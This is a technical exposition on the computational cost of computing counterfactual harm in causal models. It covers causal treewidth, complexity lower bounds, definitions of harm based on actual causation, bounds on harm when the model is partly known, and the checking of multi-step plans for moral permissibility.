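In a structural causal model, a variable's direct causes and noise determine its value, and an algorithm can use this to shrink its tables. The algorithm arranges the tables in a tree, in which neighbouring tables pass on the variables that both sides need. If the equation for a variable appears at both ends of a path through the tree, its causes and noise determine its value at each end, so the algorithm can often leave the variable out of the tables in between. This requires only that the variable be a function of its causes and noise, whatever that function is.

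Causal treewidth is the smallest width this thinning can achieve in a tree of reasonable size. It is never greater than the treewidth, and in some families of models it stays constant while the treewidth grows without limit. Han and colleagues proved that, as with treewidth, if a model has causal treewidth $w$, its twin network has causal treewidth at most $2w+1$.

They also measured widths in random models with 50 to 300 variables and up to 3, 5 or 7 direct causes per variable, drawing 50 models for each combination. Each variable with direct causes also had its own noise term. Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, so they used a standard heuristic, and the average widths below come from the orders it found.

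| Variables, without added noise | Maximum direct causes | Ordinary query | Counterfactual query | Counterfactual query with thinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 27.1 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| 300 | 7 | 114.4 | 215.1 | 178.8 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the gap between ordinary and counterfactual queries can be smaller than the worst case suggests. In the middle row, the best counterfactual width is about 1.5 times the ordinary one, instead of twice. But the number of table entries grows exponentially with width. In the middle row, the geometric mean of the total number of entries is about $2^{29.7}$ for the ordinary query and $2^{42.8}$ for the counterfactual query, roughly 9,000 times as many. In the smallest models the factor is only about 37, and both queries are quick. In the largest models both are infeasible. For some models in between, a well-equipped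 agent could compute exact expected utility but not exact harm.

The number of noise terms strongly affects the width. In a second set of random models, Han and colleagues left out the added noise terms, so all the randomness came from variables without causes. With 100 variables and up to five direct causes each, the thinned counterfactual width fell from 40.5 to 11.2. Both worlds share all the noise, so every noise term adds a link between the two halves of the twin network. But a designer can't just delete noise terms to save time, because they determine how the two worlds are coupled and therefore the harm.

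### What the end of the exponential-time hypothesis changes

Small treewidth is enough for efficient inference. In 2010 Kwisthout and colleagues showed that it is also necessary if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. They started from constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving each variable a value so that every constraint on a pair of variables holds. Their construction gives each variable a random value and adds a true-or-false node for each constraint. A chain of "and" nodes then combines these, and the last node has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when a solution exists. They arranged the chain to keep the treewidth within three of the original problem's.

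The computer scientist Dániel Marx had already derived a lower bound for constraint satisfaction from the hypothesis, and the construction extended it to inference. If the hypothesis were true, no algorithm could solve every case in time $f\cdot s^{o(k/\log k)}$, where $s$ is the size of the network, $k$ is its treewidth and $f$ is any computable function of its graph. That bound has been unsupported since October 2026, when the hypothesis was refuted. The theorem is still a valid implication, but it now shows only that a faster algorithm would refute a hypothesis already known to be false. The construction still works, so a lower bound for constraint satisfaction based on another assumption could carry over to inference in the same way.

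*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2008) proves that, for yes-or-no variables, no special kind of graph makes inference easy despite a high treewidth. In any sequence of graphs with growing treewidth, even one chosen to make inference as easy as possible, the worst-case running time grows faster than any power of the treewidth. The main assumption is that NP problems have no polynomial-time solution even if one may write a separate program for each input size (NP ⊄ P/poly). This assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, and the October result doesn't affect it.

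The proof also assumed that every graph of high treewidth can be reduced to a large square grid by deleting parts of the graph and merging neighbours. A hard problem that can be drawn without crossing lines fits into a grid, and therefore into the high-treewidth graph, so a fast method for that graph would solve the hard problem. The argument needs the side of the grid to be at least some fixed power of the treewidth, which was only a conjecture in 2008. *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem* (Chekuri and Chuzhoy, 2013) proved it, so the result now depends only on NP ⊄ P/poly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave sharper versions, with running times exponential in a power of the treewidth, but these relied on the exponential-time hypothesis.

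Causal treewidth can stay small while treewidth grows, which is consistent with their theorem. The theorem concerns algorithms that must work for any numbers in the tables, whereas thinning relies on many of the tables describing exact functions.

*Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) measures difficulty by the number of variables and by a directed variant of treewidth, and defines new complexity classes for which inference is complete. A completeness proof compares problems with each other and doesn't assume the exponential-time hypothesis.

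| Result | Assumption behind it | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harm is #P-hard, and detecting any harm is NP-hard | none | stands |
| The twin network has treewidth at most $2w+1$ | none | stands |
| No family of graphs with growing treewidth makes inference easy (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | NP ⊄ P/poly | stands |
| Running time is exponential in a power of the treewidth (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | exponential-time hypothesis | unsupported |
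| Inference needs at least roughly $s^{k/\log k}$ steps (Kwisthout and colleagues) | exponential-time hypothesis | unsupported |

All the results that researchers had derived from the hypothesis are now unsupported, but according to the blog Computational Complexity, some of them may still be true and need new proofs.

The new algorithms also apply to harm, because they count solutions. Suppose the noise consists of fair coins and each equation has only a few inputs. A designer can then write the twin network as a formula whose short clauses state the equations in both worlds and require the person to live under the default and die under the action. Each harmful noise setting gives exactly one solution, so the expected harm is the number of solutions divided by the number of noise settings. If the twin network has $N$ variables, computing harm takes time $2^{o(N)}$. This is faster than listing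 every noise setting when noise makes up a fixed share of the variables, as it does if every variable has its own coin. Breaking up equations with many inputs adds variables, which can cancel the gain. Computational Complexity notes that the new method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem for the same reason.

OpenAI's algorithm will not help any agent compute harm faster soon. The exponent in its bound, given earlier, includes an unknown constant. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, a formula with a million variables still has an exponent of about $0.97n$. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does more than try every setting. The main version does so only above $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. A faster version in an appendix needs at least $2^{131071}$ variables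 and clauses, and the observable universe has only about $2^{266}$ atoms. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on any input that a computer could store. Szeider's calculation covers only OpenAI's algorithm, and later ones may have lower thresholds. For now, an agent that needs to compute harm exactly still depends on its model having a small treewidth or causal treewidth.

### A definition of harm that requires a search

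All of this computation is for the but-for test, which counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern think this test misses some harms. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, they describe a military drone that has to distinguish a refugee camp from a nearby rebel camp. The rebels are about to attack and kill all the refugees when the drone bombs the refugee camp by mistake. The refugees would have died anyway, so the but-for test finds no harm, although most people would say the bombing harmed them.

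Their alternative uses a definition of actual causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl and later modified. Under this definition, an action caused an outcome if three conditions hold. First, both the action and the outcome occurred. Second, changing the action changes the outcome when some of the other variables, possibly none, are held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the action is enough by itself, which excludes irrelevant details. In the drone example, the rebels never killed anyone, because the bomb came first. If one holds "the rebels kill the refugees" at "no" and removes the bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. The but-for test is the special case in which one holds nothing fixed.

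Beckers and colleagues then measure the size of the harm. Let $d$ be the default utility, $o$ the actual outcome and $o'$ the outcome that an alternative action would have produced in such a test. The harm is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\},$$

for whichever alternative makes this largest. In their example, a restaurant bill is \$100, the customary tip is \$20 and a tip's utility is its value in dollars divided by 100. Alice has only \$5 in cash. If she gives the waiter all of it, she does no harm, because she could not have done better. If she gives \$1, the harm is $0.05-0.01=0.04$. If she has \$30, any tip of at least \$20 is harmless.

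This definition produces the harm rates mentioned earlier, 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in every 100. Half of those 20 would have died of the disease, but all 20 deaths count as harm because the drug killed the patients before the disease could, as the bomb did with the refugees. Treatment 1 kills nobody, but 20 patients die of the disease after taking it. Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of them, and Beckers and colleagues count the choice of treatment 1 as a cause of their deaths. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did.

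When the agent knows the noise exactly, it has no probabilities to compute, and the but-for test takes only two runs of the equations. The new definition's actual-causation test still requires a search for an alternative action and a set of variables to hold fixed. With 30 candidate variables, there are $2^{30}$ sets, about a billion, for each alternative. Checking any one set is quick, which puts this part of the problem in NP. The agent must also confirm that no smaller part of the action is enough, which requires showing that a second search would fail. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether there was harm is complete for DP, the class of problems that ask whether one NP search succeeds and another fails. If the action is a single variable, it has no smaller parts, so only the first search remains.

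Computing the size of the harm is complete for FP^NP[log n], the class of functions that a polynomial-time program can compute with a number of queries to an NP-solver proportional to the logarithm of the input size. This few queries are enough because each one can halve the range of possible harms. If an outcome has 1,000 possible utilities, about ten queries of the form "is the harm at least this large?" are enough. In the hardness proof, the action has many parts, and the difficulty comes from searching through the alternative actions. These completeness results don't depend on the exponential-time hypothesis.

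The difficulty depends on the details of the definition of causation. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) analyzes two earlier versions by Halpern and Pearl. Both allow other variables to be set to values they never had, but then require checking, for every subset of certain variables, that the original action still produces the outcome. An agent has to find a setting that passes all of these checks, which requires a search within a search. For general models, this puts both versions one level above NP and DP in the hierarchy of complexity classes. The version that Beckers and colleagues use holds variables only at their actual values, so it doesn't need the check over subsets.

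When the noise is uncertain, the agent must repeat the search for every noise setting and average the results. Treewidth methods avoid most of that work for the but-for test, but they need extra worlds if the test has several alternatives. Comparing treatment 1, treatment 2 and no treatment together takes three worlds, which raises the limit on the largest table from 4.2 million entries to $2^{33}$, or 8.6 billion, for a model with $w=10$. Beckers and colleagues also propose a version in which the agent adjusts probabilities before averaging, since people tend to ignore some small risks and exaggerate others. The adjustment applies to the probability of each complete noise setting, so the sum generally no longer splits into small tables and variable elimination stops working.

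Beckers and colleagues don't expect complexity to be a major obstacle in practice. They point out that many cases have few variables, so an agent can try every setting, and they suspect that symmetry will simplify large policy decisions. They add that the but-for test often suffices, and it only requires trying the alternative actions, which is quick if there are few of them. Trying every setting is feasible for small models, but the number of settings grows quickly, from about a million with 20 yes-or-no variables to about $10^{18}$ with 60. They give no measurements to support their conjecture about symmetry.

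Richens and colleagues use the but-for test in all their single-outcome examples. They acknowledge that the test appears to give counter-intuitive answers in some scenarios known from the study of actual causation, and they offer a path-dependent measure of harm for more complicated situations. The choice of definition matters because Beckers and colleagues attribute 16 deaths to treatment 1, even though a doctor who gave that drug left those patients no worse off than if they had stayed at home. A designer who accepts the drone example but not the search can decide in advance which variables to hold fixed. Each comparison then takes one extra run of the equations, but the agent will miss any preempted harm that the designer did not foresee.

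## How much harder is it when the model is only partly known?

A hospital may know the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, and have data on the observable variables, but it seldom knows the equations behind its patients' outcomes or how the noise is distributed. Many complete causal models fit both the graph and the data, and they can give different figures for the harm an action might do. The agent has to search all the compatible models for the lowest and highest figures, so its answer is an interval.

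### From a sum to a search

If the observable variables have finitely many values, the search needs to consider only finitely many types of patient, even though an unknown equation could be any function. A patient's noise matters only through how that patient responds to each possible cause. With one drug and one alternative, there are four types: those who live either way, those the drug saves, those it kills, and those who die either way. A modeller can then define the noise term as the patient's type. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) call this a canonical specification in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*.

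The unknowns are then the shares of the four types. In the running example, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on the drug, so the first and third shares must add up to 0.5, the first and second to 0.8, and all four to 1. The smallest and largest possible shares of patients whom the drug kills can be found by linear programming, which takes polynomial time. The answer is the interval from 0 to 0.2 found earlier.

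A more detailed graph can narrow the interval. Suppose a drug with the same survival rates works only by changing a blood marker, and no hidden factor affects both the marker and survival. The marker is high in 10% of untreated patients and 70% of treated ones. Of patients with a low marker 45% survive, and of those with a high marker 95% do. Let $m$ be the share of patients whose marker the drug lowers, and $s$ the share who would live with a low marker but die with a high one. The drug then raises the marker in a share $0.6+m$, and a high marker saves a share $0.5+s$. The drug kills a patient if it raises the marker of someone whom a high marker kills, or lowers the marker of someone whom a high marker saves, so the harm is

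$$(0.6+m)\,s+m\,(0.5+s).$$

The data are consistent with any $m$ up to 0.1 and any $s$ up to 0.05, so the harm is between 0 and 0.09. Even in the worst model consistent with the data, the benefit is 4.3 times the harm, compared with 2.5 times when the hospital knows only the survival rates.

The extra detail also makes the calculation harder, because $m$ and $s$ multiply each other and the program is no longer linear. The number of types grows quickly too. A canonical noise term needs one value for every function from the variable's causes to the variable. For a variable $V$ with observed causes $W_1,\dots,W_k$, that makes

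$$|V|^{\,|W_1|\times\cdots\times|W_k|}$$

values, where $|V|$ is the number of values $V$ can take. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes has 16 types, one with four causes has 65,536, and one with five has about 4.3 billion.

If each noise term affects only one variable, the data constrain each term separately. Zaffalon and colleagues use this to turn the model into a credal network, a Bayesian network with sets of possible probabilities in place of single numbers. Existing software can then find the exact interval. If a hidden common cause affects several variables, the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of variables it affects. In their experiments, exact computation was practical only for models with fewer than ten variables.

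### Probabilities, interventions and counterfactuals

Computer scientists have studied a more general form of this search, called satisfiability. The input is a list of statements about probabilities, and the question is whether any causal model makes all of them true. A question about worst-case harm fits this form. Write $[a]$ for the intervention of giving treatment $a$ and $[0]$ for giving none. The drug's harm can be as high as $t$ exactly when some model satisfies

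$$P([0]\,\text{lives})=0.5,\quad P([a]\,\text{lives})=0.8,\quad P([0]\,\text{lives and }[a]\,\text{dies})\ge t.$$

For $t=0.15$ such a model exists, and for $t=0.25$ none does.

*From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) determines how hard satisfiability is for statements about plain probabilities, about interventions, and about counterfactuals. Earlier work had found the three problems equally hard. All three are NP-complete if the statements only add and compare probabilities. They differ in difficulty once a statement may contain the summation sign $\sum$, which lets a short formula stand for exponentially many terms.

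For plain probabilities, an example of a hard formula is

$$\sum_{y_1}\cdots\sum_{y_n}P(\varphi)\ge 2^{n-1}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is a logical condition on $n$ variables $x_i$, whose values the model fixes, and $n$ variables $y_i$, which the sum runs over. A model exists exactly when some choice of the $x_i$ makes $\varphi$ true for at least half of the $2^n$ settings of the $y_i$. Solving this takes a search over choices of the $x_i$, and checking each choice means counting the settings of the $y_i$ that make $\varphi$ true. Such problems form the class NP^PP, and satisfiability for plain probabilities is complete for it.

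For interventions, the example is

$$\sum_{\mathbf y}P([\mathbf y]\,\psi)=2^k,$$

where $\mathbf y$ runs through all settings of $k$ yes-or-no variables. No probability exceeds 1, so the equation holds only if $\psi$ is certain under every one of the $2^k$ interventions. Further statements can fix the causal order, so that each remaining variable responds only to those before it. The problem then resembles a game in which an opponent sets some variables and the model has to answer every move. Deciding such games is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, and satisfiability for interventions is PSPACE-complete as well.

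A counterfactual formula can compare the same patient under two interventions:

$$\sum_{\mathbf v}P\bigl([\mathbf z]R\ne[\mathbf v]R\bigr)=0.$$

In this formula $\mathbf v$ sets every variable except $R$, and $\mathbf z$ is the part of $\mathbf v$ that sets $R$'s inputs. The equation requires $R$ to have the same value whether one sets only its inputs or all the other variables too, so $R$ can depend only on its inputs. Statements like this allow a short formula to describe a function whose full table is exponentially large. Dörfler and colleagues use them to encode a NEXP-complete logic problem, and prove that satisfiability for counterfactuals is NEXP-complete.

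Counterfactual statements are harder than interventional ones because they compare the model's responses to different interventions, so the algorithm has to keep the model's whole response table. An interventional statement involves one intervention at a time, so an algorithm can guess the model's response, add it to a running total and discard it, which takes little memory.

NEXP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method without assuming that P differs from NP, so no discovery like the one of October 2026 can change this result for counterfactual formulas with sums. The ordering of the three levels is less certain because it assumes that NP^PP, PSPACE and NEXP are different classes, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

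The three levels are equally hard again if formulas can also multiply probabilities, which they must do to state that two variables are independent. All three problems are then complete for the class succ-∃R. The simpler class ∃R covers deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and succ-∃R covers the same question for exponentially large systems that have a short description. Since succ-∃R contains NEXP, even the problem for plain probabilities then has no polynomial-time algorithm.

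None of these problems comes with a causal graph, although a formula can encode one. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and van der Zander, 2025) studies the case where the graph is part of the input. In the worst case, adding the graph makes the problem harder or leaves it the same, even though the graph rules out some models. This is because a graph implies that certain variables are independent, and expressing independence requires multiplying probabilities, even if the formula itself contains no products.

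| Statements allowed | Probabilities | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition only | NP | NP | NP |
| Addition and $\sum$ | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Addition and $\sum$, graph given | at least as hard as ∃R | NEXP | NEXP |
| Addition, $\sum$ and multiplication | succ-∃R | succ-∃R | succ-∃R |

Bläser and colleagues also considered models in which only a modest number of noise settings have nonzero probability, such as a model with only a few kinds of patient. When sums and multiplication are allowed, this restriction makes the problem easier for plain probabilities but not for interventions or counterfactuals.

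### What this means for a single harm query

Satisfiability is a much more general problem than a harm query. The formulas behind the NEXP result compare exponentially many interventions, whereas a harm query compares two. The three statements about the drug contain no sums or products, so they belong in the first row of the table. Deciding whether they are satisfiable is therefore no harder than a problem in NP, and it is easy with so few variables.

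*Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) shows that this holds more generally. For counterfactual statements that only add probabilities, it gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the length of the formula, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of variables and the number of values each can take. The algorithm uses a single hidden variable that selects the response function of every observed variable at once, and finds its distribution by linear programming. A hospital with few variables could therefore add a long list of trial results with little extra computation, but the factor becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows.

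Small treewidth made exact inference feasible in a known model, but it does not always make the search tractable. Ganian and colleagues measure the treewidth of a graph that links two variables whenever they appear in the same probability term. If this treewidth and the number of values are both small, satisfiability is tractable for plain probabilities, but they prove by a reduction from 3-SAT that it is still intractable for interventions.

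### Hardness on a simple graph

Bounding the effect of an action can be hard even if the causal graph is simple. A polytree is a graph with at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. When all the probabilities are known, inference on a polytree takes polynomial time. *Causal Expectation-Maximisation* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2021) proves that inference becomes NP-hard when the noise distributions are not known.

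Their proof builds on a 2002 result by José Carlos Ferreira da Rocha and Fabio Cozman, who showed that finding the highest possible probability of one variable in a credal network is NP-hard even on a polytree. The network in that result has a chain of variables, each an exact function of the one before it and of a separate root variable. Only the roots have uncertain probabilities. Zaffalon and colleagues treat the functions as the equations of a causal model and the roots as its noise, and add an action at the start of the chain. A fast method for finding the largest possible effect of that action would then solve the credal network problem quickly too.

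Finding the highest possible harm is therefore NP-hard too. Suppose patients always live under the default, and die under the alternative exactly when the last variable in the chain is true. The highest possible harm is then the highest possible probability that this variable is true.

The proof takes the sets of possible noise distributions as given, but good data can shrink them. If each noise term affects only one variable and the hospital observes every variable in the chain, the data fix the probabilities at each link. The effect of an intervention can then be computed quickly by multiplying along the chain. The proof therefore applies to models with gaps in the data, and doesn't show how hard it is to bound a counterfactual when the data are complete.

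### Sampling the compatible models

Exact intervals are often infeasible to compute, so Zaffalon and colleagues approximate them by finding one compatible model at a time. They assume that the equations are known, or that the modeller uses canonical ones, so only the noise distribution is unknown. Their method adapts expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for fitting models with unobserved variables.

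Each run starts from a random guess at the noise distribution. For every record in the data, the algorithm computes how probable each noise value is under the current guess, which is the abduction step of a counterfactual calculation. It then averages these probabilities over the $N$ records to get a new guess:

$$P_{\text{new}}(u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{records }v}P_{\text{old}}(u\mid v).$$

The new guess always fits the data at least as well as the old one, and the algorithm repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. The result is a complete causal model, which a twin network uses to compute the harm. Runs from different starting points usually end at different models, so the lowest and highest harm found over many runs form the approximate interval.

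As an example, take a trial with 100 untreated patients, of whom 50 survive, and 100 treated patients, of whom 80 survive. Let the first guess give each of the four types a share of 0.25. An untreated survivor is then equally likely to be someone who lives either way or someone the drug would kill. A treated patient who died is equally likely to be someone the drug killed or someone who would have died anyway. The type that the drug kills therefore gets half of the 50 untreated survivors and half of the 20 treated deaths, and its new share is 35/200, or 0.175. Further rounds bring it down to 0.1. Other starts lead elsewhere:

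| Lives either way | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug | Dies either way | Harm after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.185 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.015 |

All three final models reproduce the survival rates exactly. Together they give a range of 0.015 to 0.185, but the true interval is 0 to 0.2.

The range never extends beyond the true interval, because every run that fits the data perfectly ends at a compatible model, whose harm must lie in that interval. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore call the range an inner approximation. Its upper end is at most the worst-case harm, and usually below it. In the example, an agent with $\lambda=1.6$ requires the benefit to be at least 2.6 times the harm. The benefit is 0.485 at a harm of 0.185, which is just enough, but 0.5 at a harm of 0.2, which is too little. An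 agent that treated the range as the full interval would accept the drug even though the harm–benefit guarantee fails in a compatible model.

A run could also stop at a model that does not fit the data as well as possible. The 2021 paper argued that this cannot happen, but the 2023 version makes a weaker claim. In it, Zaffalon and colleagues compare each run's final fit with the best fit the data allow, which is easy to compute, and discard any run that falls short, though they had never seen one do so.

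The method's runs use only the data and the equations, not the query, so an agent that considers many actions can store the resulting models and reuse them to compute the harm of each action.

### How many runs are enough?

Let $a$ and $b$ be the ends of the range after $n$ runs and $L=b-a$ its width. Zaffalon and colleagues assume that the runs fall uniformly over the true interval. They then derive the probability that the true interval extends no more than $\varepsilon L$ beyond the range at either end:

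$$\frac{1-2(1+\varepsilon)^{-k}+(1+2\varepsilon)^{-k}}{1-L^{k}\,[\,1+k(1-L)\,]},\qquad\text{where }k=n-2.$$

Unless the range covers most of the scale from 0 to 1, the denominator is close to 1. They report that 20 runs give 95% credibility with an error $\varepsilon$ of 17%. The formula gives only about 89% for those values, and reaching 95% takes about 26 runs. If every run returns the same number, the true interval is probably a single point. They report needing 6 identical runs for 95% credibility and 9 for 99%, but the formula gives 8 and 10.

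The uniform assumption matters more than these small differences. If runs tend to finish near the middle of the interval, they seldom reach its ends, and the formula is overconfident. In the 2023 paper, Zaffalon and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the more flexible beta distribution, fitted to the runs. But the agent must still infer the unseen ends from the runs it already has.

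The measured errors are small. Most of the tests estimate the probability that an outcome would occur with a certain cause and not without it. If the outcome is bad and the default is to avoid the cause, this probability is the harm rate. In the 2021 experiments, on 460 models built around chains of 5 to 10 yes-or-no variables, the average error at the ends of the interval fell below 0.01 within 20 runs. The 2023 experiments used 101 random models with 5 to 19 variables. With fewer than 200 runs, the error was below a tenth of the interval's width in most cases. However, exact intervals were available only for the smaller models with a simple noise structure. For the others, Zaffalon and colleagues compared the results with a slightly widened interval from more than 300 runs of the same method, so the measured errors could leave out any part of the true interval that the method rarely reaches.

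Zaffalon and colleagues compared approximate and exact results on the Asia network, a textbook model of lung disease. They computed how far each of five factors causes shortness of breath. After 71 runs, the approximate interval matched the exact one to two decimal places for four factors, including bronchitis, at 0.65 to 0.76. For smoking, the exact interval was 0.23 to 0.53 and the approximate one was 0.24 to 0.51, so the method understated the worst-case harm of smoking by about 0.02.

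The method also works on models too large for exact computation. In a study of where cancer patients die, one variable had four causes and so needed 65,536 noise values, which ruled out the credal network algorithms. Expectation-maximisation completed 160 runs in about 75 minutes. The results showed that home care from a charity called Triangolo would make the difference between dying in hospital and at home for 30% to 31% of patients, compared with at most 10% for making patients or their families more aware that death was near.

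### When the exact interval is wrong

Even an exact interval is exact only for the frequencies in the data, which may differ from those in the population. Zaffalon and colleagues illustrate this with data on 700 patients and a causal model that could have produced them. By the usual bounds, at most 1.5% of patients would recover with the treatment but not without it, whereas in the model 15% would. The bounds on the share of patients harmed by the treatment are 9.9% and 11.3%, but the share in the model is 17.4%.

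They describe such data as "not at all unlikely" under the model, but the model predicts that 47% of treated women recover, and in the data only 1 of 110 did. The chance of so few recoveries is less than 1 in $10^{28}$. The example proves that sampling error can push the true harm outside the interval, but it greatly exaggerates the error likely with 700 patients. The risk is more serious for small groups, such as patients with a rare allergy, where a few chance outcomes can shift the frequencies a lot. More expectation-maximisation runs would not reduce this error, because every run fits the same data.

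## What does choosing among many-step plans add?

A doctor who adjusts a treatment every month has to choose a sequence of actions, and so does a robot with a long task. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences. The agent has to evaluate how much harm each plan it considers would do, and it has to search for a good plan. One of these tasks can take far more computation than the other.

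Finding a plan is hard even when the planner ignores harm. In classical planning, the world is deterministic and a state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is open. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) notes that deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete. A model with only 30 facts has about a billion states, and the shortest plan may pass through many of them.

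Evaluating a given plan is much easier than finding one. In a deterministic world, the agent runs the plan, runs the default plan from the same starting point, and compares the results. Avoiding harm in this sense doesn't make the search much harder, because the agent can run the default plan once, note which bad facts are absent at the end, and add their absence to the goal. The result is another classical planning problem.

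### Checking a plan for harm

The check becomes harder if the agent has to compare the plan with more than one alternative. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, study deterministic plans in which each action and fact has a moral value. Under their do-no-harm principle, a plan is permissible only if no combination of skipped actions would have avoided any bad fact in its final state. If skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the agent skips the later one too.

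The test considers combinations of actions because comparing the whole plan with doing nothing can miss a harm. Suppose a robot puts out a fire and later relights it. The building burns down, as it would have if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot had skipped only relighting the fire, the building would have survived, so the plan fails the test.

In a plan with 30 actions, there are about a billion combinations of actions to skip. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking that none of them avoids the harm is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to verify. Here the proof is a set of actions that avoids the harm if skipped. To show hardness, they turn any 3-SAT formula into a plan. Each early action switches one variable to "true", so skipping it leaves the variable "false". Later actions check the clauses. The second-to-last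 action removes a harm if every clause is satisfied, and the last action restores it. Skipping actions can therefore avoid the harm exactly when the formula has a solution.

They also analyse five other principles:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | skipping actions would not have avoided any bad fact in the final state | co-NP-complete |
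| Do no instrumental harm | no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | its actions are not bad in themselves, its goals are good, it does no instrumental harm and the final state is good on balance | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would have avoided any bad fact in the final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | no other plan reaches a better final state | PSPACE-complete |

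The Asimovian and utilitarian principles are the hardest to check because checking them requires comparing the plan with every other possible plan, which amounts to solving the planning problem again. Verifying that a plan does no harm is therefore easier in this setting than verifying that it is the best one, provided that P, co-NP and PSPACE are different classes.

None of these principles weighs harm against benefit as harm-penalised utility does. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. The do-no-harm principle forbids diverting it, however many people that would save. The theorems also assume that the agent knows exactly what will happen. If outcomes are uncertain, the agent must also average over the noise, which is hard even for a single action.

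Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, replace the do-no-harm test with a simpler one. A plan fails if a bad fact holds at the end and some action in the plan produced it. They add a marker to the model for each bad fact. Any action that makes the fact true switches the marker on, and any action that makes it false switches the marker off. The goal requires that no bad fact hold while its marker is on. An ordinary planner given this modified model finds only permissible plans, but it has to track one more yes-or-no variable for each bad fact.

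Because the simpler test involves no counterfactual, it attributes harm to the agent for producing a bad fact that would have come about anyway. It also misses harm that the agent only makes possible, for example by leaving a gate open so that a child can reach a pond.

Stenseke (2023) surveys such results in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The difficulties he lists include the number of possible plans, causal inference and environments the agent can only partly observe. His conclusion applies to agents that must satisfy a moral theory perfectly in every case. An agent that only has to keep harm below a certain share of benefit may accept a plan that is good enough, and fall back on the default when it can't verify that any plan is better.

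### Choosing whom to treat

Noise makes both evaluation and search harder. *An Algorithm and Complexity Results for Causal Unit Selection* (2023) measures the combined effect for the problem of choosing people. Huang and Darwiche assume a fully known causal model and look for the kind of person, or "unit", that responds best to an action. A typical use is to find customers who will renew a subscription only if they get an offer, while avoiding those who will renew only if they don't. A hospital can use the same method to decide which patients should get a drug.

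The objective is a weighted sum of counterfactual probabilities. A harm-averse hospital with $\lambda=1$ gives a weight of 1 to patients the drug saves, −2 to patients it kills, 0 to those who would survive either way, and 0 to those who would die either way. Huang and Darwiche require nonnegative weights that add up to 1, but any objective of this form can be rewritten to meet that requirement without changing how it ranks groups. Here, the hospital can add 2 to every weight and divide by the new total of 7.

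Unit selection, which combines a search over groups with a count within each group, is NP^PP-complete. If the characteristics that define the groups include every noise variable in the model, nothing is left to average over, and the problem is only NP-complete.

As with a single action, the difficulty doesn't come from harm. Even if a drug harms nobody, finding a group in which it saves more than half can be NP^PP-complete when survival depends on a formula that combines characteristics the hospital can see with coin flips it can't. Huang and Darwiche's proof likewise converts unit selection into a question about ordinary conditional probabilities, and converts such questions back into unit selection.

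Choosing a plan with 20 yes-or-no decisions, all fixed in advance, is a problem of the same type, because the plan is also a setting of 20 variables. Finding the best plan can take far more computation than evaluating one. Suppose the plan acts on a chain of states, each depending on the previous state, the latest decision and some noise. Variable elimination can evaluate a given plan by moving along the chain with small tables. To find the best plan, it has to sum out all the states before it maximises over the decisions, because the order of sums and maxima matters. This leaves a single table covering all 20 decisions, with about a million entries. With 60 decisions, the table would have about $10^{18}$ entries.

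The counterfactual part of the objective adds less than this. Huang and Darwiche show that an objective with one outcome variable raises the width from $w$ to at most $3w+3$, where $w$ is the smallest width of an elimination order that leaves the unit variables until last. If the objective doesn't depend on what has already happened to the person, the limit is $2w+2$. Neither limit grows with the number of terms in the objective. The later method in *Causal Unit Selection using Tractable Arithmetic Circuits* (2024) was orders of magnitude faster than variable elimination in the paper's tests, though the problem is still NP^PP-complete in the worst case.

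### Charging harm one step at a time

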